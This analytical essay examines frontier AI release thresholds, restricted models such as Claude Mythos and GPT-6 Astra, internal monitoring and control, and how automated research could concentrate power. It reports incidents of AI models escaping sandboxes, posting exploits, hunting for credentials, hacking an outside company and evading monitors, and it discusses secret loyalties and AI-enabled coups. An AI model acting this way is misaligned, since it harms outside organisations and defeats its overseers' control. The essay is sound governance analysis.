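OpenAI's clause takes effect after a rival has released something dangerous, while under Anthropic's revision a rival need only be close behind. Neither change requires anyone to publish weights, which weakens the reply that thresholds are too porous to keep capabilities exclusive. A looser rule on release could give outsiders a stronger model, but dropping a promise to pause lets the developer build and use stronger models that outsiders don't have, which makes the counterweight problem worse. Meta's 2026 revision had a similar effect when it replaced "stop" with "develop with mitigations".

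### Brooks's objection

In his AI Frontiers commentary in favour of open release, Ben Brooks argued that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier. He saw a wider pattern, as Meta was also becoming more reluctant to publish its best models. Both companies cited uncertainty about risk. But the newest models are always the least understood, so if uncertainty is enough to block a release, it will always block open models at the frontier and permit them only once something better exists.

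He thinks this would leave workers, small businesses and public agencies renting essential tools from a few companies, which he calls digital feudalism. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Those measures include screening by DNA synthesis companies and repairs by software security companies. But he accepts that developers could be required to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision.

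OpenAI's fixed threshold supports his worry more than he claimed. A rule that open models must stay behind the best closed ones would let them improve as the frontier advances, whereas OpenAI's threshold stays the same. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. After that, OpenAI could keep publishing the weights of stronger general-purpose models only if it had safeguards that survive retraining or changed its rules.

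The best reply to Brooks is that evidence of harm may appear only after release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Requiring confident evidence, as Brooks does, is therefore much riskier for open releases than for most of the technologies he compares them with.

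Brooks's August 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages has also become hard to defend. Six months later, Zhang notes, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Brooks could still say that this falls short of his standard, since failing to rule out such help is weaker than showing it.

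The reply justifies withholding some weights, but it doesn't reduce the dependence that worries Brooks. Making society more resistant to attack would help with both the risk and the dependence, because capabilities become safer to publish as defences improve. Wallace and colleagues also call for investment in these defences, and in methods that stop users from retraining a model for dangerous tasks. Without either, the gap Brooks describes will remain.

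### No successor so far

OpenAI appears not to have released stronger general-purpose weights since gpt-oss. In 2026 a contributor to *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on the company's forum, was still asking for a successor trained on the outputs of GPT-5.5. The request is weak evidence about OpenAI's plans, and the company has not said that it is withholding a successor because of a threshold. Cost or commercial strategy could explain the lack of a release just as well.

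OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but by August the company was planning to revise it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That month OpenAI also said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. As far as is known, OpenAI's strongest downloadable general-purpose model was still the one that had roughly matched o4-mini a year earlier.

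## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: restricted for outsiders, used by their makers

Meta's Muse Spark trailed several rivals when Meta kept it closed, and gpt-oss trailed the best closed models when OpenAI published it. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are harder cases, because each was far better than its developer's earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Each company's staff could do more with its model than most outsiders could. But neither company was likely to publish the weights anyway, so these cases are more relevant to the premise that developers keep using models they withhold than to the premise that thresholds stop open releases.

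### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, instead offering it to members of a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), and the rest are Apple, Cisco, Nvidia, Broadcom, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay.

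OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to generate fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. The feared harms had not appeared. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic had much firmer evidence for its concerns about Mythos Preview. On a test using vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of what the program executed on ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 managed once. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by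 connecting to it.

These are Anthropic's own results. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, independently reported that maintainers had suddenly begun taking AI-written security reports seriously. His experience supports the general trend but does not confirm Anthropic's numbers.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so Anthropic was also withholding abilities that had little to do with hacking. Mathematicians, for example, had to do without a model that scored 97.6% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6.

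Anthropic used earlier versions of Claude Mythos internally, and the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, describes incidents from that use. One version escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites. In another incident, the model searched running processes for credentials to messaging services and source control.

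According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wanted to make models this capable generally available, but said it knew of no developer with safeguards robust enough to prevent their misuse for cyberattacks.

Anthropic later solved this by offering one model in two versions. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, while general customers get Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives an idea of how much performance ordinary customers lose to the safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic lists a score for Mythos but not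 for Fable.

| Group | Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | Later Mythos and Fable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Internal use, including of earlier versions | Run and test both versions |
| Chosen companies | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, then about 150 more | Mythos, for vetted security teams and life scientists |
| Governments | No agency among the named partners; Anthropic consulted the US government on the expansion | The US government suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
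| Paying customers | No access | Fable, with safeguards |
| Public | No weights | No weights |

### Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement through its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made Astra the first model to receive that rating.

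A model is Critical in this category if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model, and used two zero-day flaws it discovered during the test. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that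 ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

The definition refers to "many" systems, but the expert-led examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously or relied partly on unpublished evidence. It had a commercial reason not to give the Critical rating, because a model rated Critical needs stronger safeguards before release.

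OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's most capable broadly deployed model. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, the general version refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers initially got the advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before release.

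Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. The stated reason for withholding it was therefore its reliability, not a dangerous new ability. This makes the model a less obvious source of power for OpenAI, because a model that oversteps its instructions can harm its owner too.

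| Group | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | Research and practical work, with monitoring | Development and safety testing |
| Chosen companies | Advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow | No release announced |
| Governments | OpenAI planned evaluations by government agencies before release | No access announced |
| Paying customers | The general version, with safeguards | No release |
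| Public | No weights | No weights |

A developer that declines to release a finished model can still study it and train it further. Later in the autumn OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its staff had also been using internally, according to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the category that covers a model's help in building its successors.

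### Rules for research and internal use

OpenAI requires safeguards for a model rated Critical even during development, so in August it paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. For two weeks it also stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

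These pauses also followed an accident in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and another unreleased model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but it could have done more damage in a similar escape.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the three-stage system the company had built by then. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

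During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments with no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers isolate the whole computing cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses before a model in training does.

In **internal deployment**, employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post. Isolation can no longer be the main safeguard, so OpenAI relies more on training the model to respect limits and on monitoring, which covers every internal deployment in which the model uses tools.

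**External deployment** gives access to outsiders who may want to do harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards against its users, such as refusals, classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and tighter limits for suspicious accounts.

Under OpenAI's August monitoring rules, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

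OpenAI has also interrupted its own work when rules or safeguards failed. In July it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring. On 20 September a research model in training used a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. It has since built a control room that can stop a research model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order.

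OpenAI kept using models that outsiders could not fully use, but its own use had limits and drawbacks. Someone who assumes that a withheld model gives its owner months of unrestricted use will probably overestimate how much the owner gains.

### Accidents, theft and the owner's purposes

Most of these rules are meant to stop the model from doing something nobody authorised or to stop people from stealing it. They do much less to limit what OpenAI itself chooses to do with the model.

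Accidents are a real danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that Anthropic models also broke into outside organisations from a test environment, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by both companies' models against real people and organisations. Better training seems to help. In an OpenAI test where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without safeguards, while Astra never did.

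But Astra was also harder to monitor. It revealed less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI's growing reliance on monitoring during internal use is therefore a risk, although these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to misbehave.

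OpenAI encrypts checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and restricts access to the weights to prevent theft, but it may still be vulnerable to people who already work there. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of a Reuters investigation, cites five people who said staff had warned that access to internal documents and code was too broad. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate systems and does not store model weights in the shared code repository. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. According to court documents, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. If the accusation is true, it shows how an insider can use the company's AI for private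 ends.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and explicitly applies the second to internal development as well as external use. A monitor can check whether a model has exceeded its authorised scope, but within OpenAI the company decides what that scope is. Limiting the company's own purposes would require a different kind of rule.

Suppose OpenAI's leaders ask staff to use Astra to repair the company's software, design a cheaper successor, and look for zero-day flaws in a competitor's products. A monitor would have no reason to flag the repairs or the successor, although the successor might strengthen OpenAI's position more than any cyberattack could. The search for flaws might trigger an alert, particularly if Astra entered a system without permission, but the employees who respond to the alert would ultimately work for the leaders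 who ordered the search.

OpenAI has some internal restraints. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Employees could also refuse to help or speak publicly. By the release of GPT-6.2, OpenAI said its internal security measures addressed both malicious misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by models. Those measures should help against a rogue employee, but much less against a use that senior management has approved, since OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. Laws and outside audits could add restraints that management cannot waive.

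### The case for giving defenders a head start

The best argument for unequal access is that a general release would give attackers and defenders the same model on the same day. An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, while a maintainer has to find and fix as many as possible, then distribute the fixes. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview, perhaps without safeguards, within 6 to 12 months, so restricted access gave defenders that long to prepare.

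They used some of the time well. Within about two months, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Checking the reports, telling maintainers and getting repairs installed now slowed the partners more than finding flaws did. Many used Mythos Preview to help write the repairs.

A developer can also supervise a few hundred organisations more closely than millions of customers. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

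Nick Mo, chief executive of the security company Ridge Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that open-weight models already had similar capabilities and that criminals were using versions with the refusals removed. On this view, restrictions mainly hold back honest customers. Mo is right that restrictions do little once attackers have an equally good model, but Mo's remarks include no measurements showing that they already had one. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview makes it unlikely that any model with only broadly similar abilities would have been as useful to attackers in April as Mythos Preview.

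The head start also reached few of the people it was meant to protect. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200, at most one in a thousand, had access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion. Users of widely shared software benefit when others repair it, but a city or hospital with its own old software does not.

This defence justifies access for people who repair software and for staff who have to test the model and build its safeguards, but not every other use a developer might make of the model while it is restricted. If Anthropic or OpenAI also uses a restricted model to gain an advantage over its competitors, it needs a different justification.

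### The power to choose partners

Choosing who gets a head start is also a form of power, even when the choice is sensible. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good way to protect many people quickly, but it favours large organisations. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. A smaller bank with the same kind of flaw in its systems had to wait or rely on weaker tools.

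The developers also have a financial reason to control access. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, according to Fortune (2026). A company that both sells the best defensive tools and decides who gets them has an incentive to favour valuable customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners and also offered Mythos Preview through their cloud services. This doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI chose anyone improperly, but an applicant who suspects favouritism has little recourse because no other supplier can provide the same model.

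Governments can override the developers' choices. The US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to apologise to customers during the suspension. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Supporters of open weights warn about depending on models that can be cut off this way, but a government that feared an attack would see the ability to cut off access as a strong reason to keep such a model closed.

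John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the companies could not be trusted to police themselves and needed meaningful outside oversight. Oversight could cover the choice of partners, because the safety argument for a small group does not require the developer to select its members. An independent body could publish the criteria, hear appeals and choose the same number of organisations, and the developer could monitor them just as closely.

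### A threshold with no open release to block

Anthropic sells Claude as a service and had shown no sign of planning to publish the weights of Mythos Preview. OpenAI had kept its flagship models closed for years. If neither company had found dangerous cyber abilities, more customers would have had the full models sooner, but still only through the owner's servers. The restrictions therefore limited hosted access but did not deprive the public of open-weight models that could check power.

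OpenAI judged Astra safe to release partly because it could monitor users, treat risky accounts differently and stop a task while it was running. These safeguards depend on hosting the model, so OpenAI could not have published Astra's weights on the same safety case, even if its business strategy had favored an open release.

Neither company had released comparable open weights, so the nearest limit on their power was competition from other closed developers. In Anthropic's own comparison from November, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a software engineering test, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. Gemini beat Fable on a test of business tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%. These results suggest that none of the three companies had a decisive advantage, at least in the models they were selling. But the results are weak evidence about unreleased models, and customers who rely on this competition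 have no alternative if one company pulls ahead or the companies agree to restrict the same abilities.

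## Automated AI research: power that misuse thresholds do not measure

Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could pull ahead of the other two if its models took over much of the research needed to build their successors, since each generation would speed up work on the next. This possibility challenges the premise that a decisive advantage requires capabilities above a release threshold. Most thresholds measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and a model could transform a company's research without helping much with either.

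The premise is stronger for AI research than this suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI test directly for the ability to do it. It is weaker for other sources of power, such as surveillance. Even where a research threshold exists, the measures it requires mostly target theft and accidents, and do much less to limit what a company's leaders may do with the model.

### What the frameworks measure

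The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in settings where sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that can automate research. The policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, so a company can withhold a model even when no threshold requires it.

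OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out manipulation, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control. These categories may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The table compares three companies' frameworks with abilities that could give a model's holder power over other people.

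| Ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical levels | High and critical levels |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High and Critical levels | High and critical levels |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Only in the second framework | No separate category |
| Escape from human control | Threshold for misaligned models | Under study; a tier in the second framework | A risk category |
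| Faster AI research | Threshold | High and Critical levels | Assessed, at least for Muse Spark |
| Mass skilled labour | Research teams only | AI researchers only | No threshold |
| Surveillance | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Military and political use | Weapons research named but not yet tested | Only the weapons and cyberattacks above; nuclear under study | Only the weapons and cyberattacks above |
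| Concentrated power itself | No threshold, but a stated concern | No threshold | No threshold |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might evade human control, but it has no level for concentrated power either.

Anthropic comes closest. It justifies its research threshold partly by the danger of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and names energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI as fields where fast progress could cause such disruptions. For now it tests only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess than the others.

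The omission is understandable, because OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could do is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Concentrated power might well be impossible to remedy, but OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and economic losses, and a small group could take control of a country without causing many of these. Power is also hard to measure by testing a model before release, because it depends on who holds the model, and an army would gain far more power from it than a small business would.

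The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, also leaves concentrated power out of its chapters, which cover malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks to jobs and human autonomy. India's technology minister does mention the subject in a foreword. The companies' categories influence law as well. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Companies may be slow to notice what they have missed, since most of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

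### Help for the weak and help for the strong

A model crosses Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Such help could greatly increase what a terrorist cell can do but add almost nothing to the abilities of a state that already employs weapons scientists. The threshold therefore doesn't measure how much a model helps those who already have extensive expertise and resources, which is the help that power over rivals depends on.

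A model could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory protocol but be a mediocre programmer and strategist. Its developer would be right to withhold the weights, but would gain almost nothing from being the only one to have them. Muse Spark was a mild version of this case. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold involves a stronger user, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The threshold measures whether a model can replace specialists of whom perhaps a few hundred exist, but a large state could hire some of them.

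An ability that gives its user power can also fall outside every threshold. Suppose a government collects the messages of 50 million people, who each send 100 a day. If an official can read 5,000 messages a day, the government needs a million readers, and many of them might refuse the work or warn their friends. A model that can read and sort ordinary text could replace them. At 50 tokens a message, it would process 250 billion tokens a day, which would cost $25,000 at ten cents per million tokens. These numbers are invented, but even at a hundred times that price, the model would cost far less than a million salaries.

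None of the frameworks in the table has a threshold that would stop a developer from publishing such a model. The government's critics could then download it too, but they would not have the messages or the police. They could use it to search leaked documents or write better encryption software. That would help them, but not enough to offset the government's advantage, so open weights would fail to check its power even though nobody had withheld the model.

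This is not yet a decisive advantage, because other governments could do the same at home and none would overpower the rest. But it shows that a model can be below the release threshold and still harm the distribution of power.

### When AI research crosses a threshold

Anthropic considers its research threshold met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated research. Progress would have to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and progress would have to be on track to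 accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer uses three times as much computing power as before and makes its training methods three times as efficient. Its effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, and the factor would be 9 × 9 = 81.

OpenAI sets one level below this and one above it. A model is High in self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can, for several months, keep making improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time each would have taken in 2024. On the baseline in the previous paragraph, progress at five times the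 normal rate would give roughly a 59,000-fold (9⁵) increase in one year.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a forum about AI risk, argues that the speed test comes too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress. That is about right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the normal pace produce 35 months of progress. If OpenAI acted after three months, the figure would be 15. The other test, a superhuman research scientist, might also be met sooner. The post's stronger objections are that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

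It proposes that an independent body should order a halt once a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. An outside judge would be a clear improvement, but the measurement would be difficult because evaluators would need many tasks of that length and reliable estimates of how long people take to complete them.

### Theft, accidents and the people in charge

At the High level, OpenAI's entries for biology and cybersecurity require both strong security and safeguards against misuse, but its entry for self-improvement requires only strong security. A separate provision requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category. The second premise therefore holds for OpenAI from a fairly early stage, because a model that is a good research assistant already needs security that rules out publishing its weights, whether or not it could help a terrorist.

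There is good reason to stop a criminal or hostile state from copying a system that speeds up research, but the same controls also keep it from everyone else, which protects the company's lead. OpenAI tightened internal use of Astra because of the model's cyber abilities and its capacity to act autonomously. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent only after it had passed alignment tests and a period of restricted use. A model as good at research but poor at hacking might have faced fewer restrictions.

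OpenAI requires a halt at the Critical level because capabilities might grow faster than its ability to oversee them. A halt would also limit the company's power while it lasted. However, OpenAI could end the halt by writing suitable standards and meeting them, and the rule does not require those standards to restrict the company's own leaders.

Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious research on security, tests of its models' alignment, and logs of all critical AI development, which its models search for suspicious conduct by employees and other models. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, saying that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even insiders with the most access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls that the chief executive cannot easily get around.

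That recommendation addresses the power of the people in charge more directly than anything in OpenAI's research thresholds. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, but it makes an exception when it is clearly in the lead. If it has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to make a strong safety case along the lines of the recommendations. It also promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has made that case or no longer has a significant lead.

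This is the situation in which exclusive power is most worrying, so the promise is valuable, but it leaves a lot to Anthropic. The company decides whether the evidence of a lead is clear. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve the risk assessment, including any part about the chief executive's own access, before sending it to the board. An outside reviewer must examine the full assessment if it covers a model above the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The policy is about catastrophes, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, so it probably would not cover a gradual, lawful accumulation of market power.

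Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose much greater risks from automated research or misalignment than any it has analysed publicly. Outsiders would then learn about a hidden lead sooner, though they could not use the model.

### How a small group could do without other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why the conduct of insiders matters so much. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or carry it out badly, according to Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*. AI could remove this check if it became better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials would be best placed to exploit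 that, including in established democracies, according to the summary.

One of the three mechanisms the report identifies is an AI workforce that is loyal only to an institution's leaders. If a president orders officials to ignore an election result, some will resign and others will go to court, but AI systems trained to obey the president would do neither. The president would only need models in the right jobs, even if everyone else had models that were just as good. A copy on a citizen's laptop would not change whom the government's systems obeyed.

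AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Someone who controls training might make a model serve a particular person while it appeared to serve its users, and the model might then spread through a civil service or an army. If it also did AI research, it could train its successors to have the same loyalty. Publishing a model would let more people look for a secret loyalty, but nobody can find one just by reading the weights, and an open model that had one would carry it to every user. Anthropic plans to search its logs for training data that conflict with its constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave. This search might catch some attempts to train in a secret loyalty.

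Exclusive access is the mechanism closest to the argument about open weights. Davidson and colleagues describe senior officials in a company or government who alone can use superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence, and who build up their power until they can stage a coup. They distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within them, and automated research could worsen both. A project whose models improve themselves may get far ahead of its competitors, and it needs fewer researchers who might object or talk to the press.

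Open weights help against exclusive access if a comparable model arrives soon enough. They help much less against a loyal workforce or a hidden loyalty, and the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose, such as audits and shared access, do not depend on publishing weights. The whole argument also depends on AI surpassing the best experts at seizing power, and the further a model falls short of that, the more people a plotter still has to persuade.

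### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's strongest claim about its own research is its rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, which treats the model as comparable to a capable assistant for each of its researchers. That is a large change from 2024, but the rating describes the help researchers receive, and the company's models might not improve any faster as a result. OpenAI also used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare Astra's conduct with that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The number suggests that staff give AI a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how valuable that work was.

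Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, which it then defined somewhat differently. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. In July it revised the threshold after discussing the possibility that overall progress might stay level or slow down even though it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue.

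AI could do a large share of the work with only a modest effect on speed. If AI takes over a share *s* of the research and does that part *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*), a formula known as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
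|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

A company could truthfully report that AI does half of its research and still be working less than twice as fast. To reach OpenAI's fivefold mark, AI would have to do at least 80% of the work, and the remainder may include waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. The formula can also underestimate the effect, since researchers with plentiful programming help may try things they would never have attempted without it. Anthropic notes in its policy that even doubling research effort need not double progress.

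### The same weights and a hundred times the computing power

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do a researcher's work, and that each copy needs eight chips. A large company has 80,000 chips and a university consortium has 800. Both have the same model.

| | Company | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80,000 | 800 |
| Copies running at once | 10,000 | 100 |
| Time for a project of 10,000 researcher-days | 1 day | 100 days |
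| Time to train a successor that needs 7.2 million chip-days | 90 days | 9,000 days, or almost 25 years |

The consortium now has 100 copies of the model that can do research without rest, and nobody can take them away. That may be enough to find the flaws in its own software. But the company can attempt a hundred times as many projects, and only the company can realistically train the next model.

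The consortium would do better to wait until training took less compute. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, and the consortium learned of every improvement, its best plan would be to wait three years and then train for about eleven months. It would have the successor almost four years after the company began training its own. It could also rent chips, but then it would depend on the firms that own them, some of which develop frontier models themselves.

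A hundredfold advantage in computing power may produce less than a hundredfold advantage in discoveries, because many copies would repeat each other's ideas or pursue poor ones. If research output grew only with the square root of computing power, the company would make ten times as much progress as the consortium. That is still a large advantage, and publishing weights does not reduce it.

### Whether a research lead compounds

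People who expect a runaway lead think AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty of research. Suppose each new generation of models makes research *g* times as fast, but the next generation takes *h* times as much work. The time between generations is multiplied by *h*/*g* at each step. If *g* is 2 and *h* is 1.5, a first interval of 12 months falls to 9 and then to less than 7. If the values are swapped, it grows to 16 months and then to 21. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the ratio could change over time. Bengio and colleagues think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

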